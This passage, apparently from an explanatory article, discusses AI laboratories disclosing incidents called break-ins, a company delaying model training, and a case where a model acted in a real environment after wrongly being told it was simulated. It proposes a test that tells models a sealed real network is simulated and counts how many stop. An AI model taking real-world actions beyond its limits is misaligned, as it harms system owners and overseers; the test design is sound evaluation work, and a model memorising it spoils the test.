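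The companies disclosed the break-ins, and outsiders could study them, but it is less clear how much else changed as a result. Several more disclosures followed the first, which might mean that the companies had failed to learn from it, or that it had prompted them to search their own records. Pendleton and colleagues report that prominent AI laboratories have recently called for slowing their own development for safety reasons. But when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in November that the company had delayed training its next model, he said no incident had prompted the decision.

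Fixing the configuration mistake would prevent the same accident, but it would not make a model more cautious the next time somebody wrongly tells it that its surroundings are simulated. To find out whether the developers have made new models more cautious, outside testers could put the models in a sealed copy of a real network, tell them it is simulated, leave realistic clues that it is real, and count how many stop.
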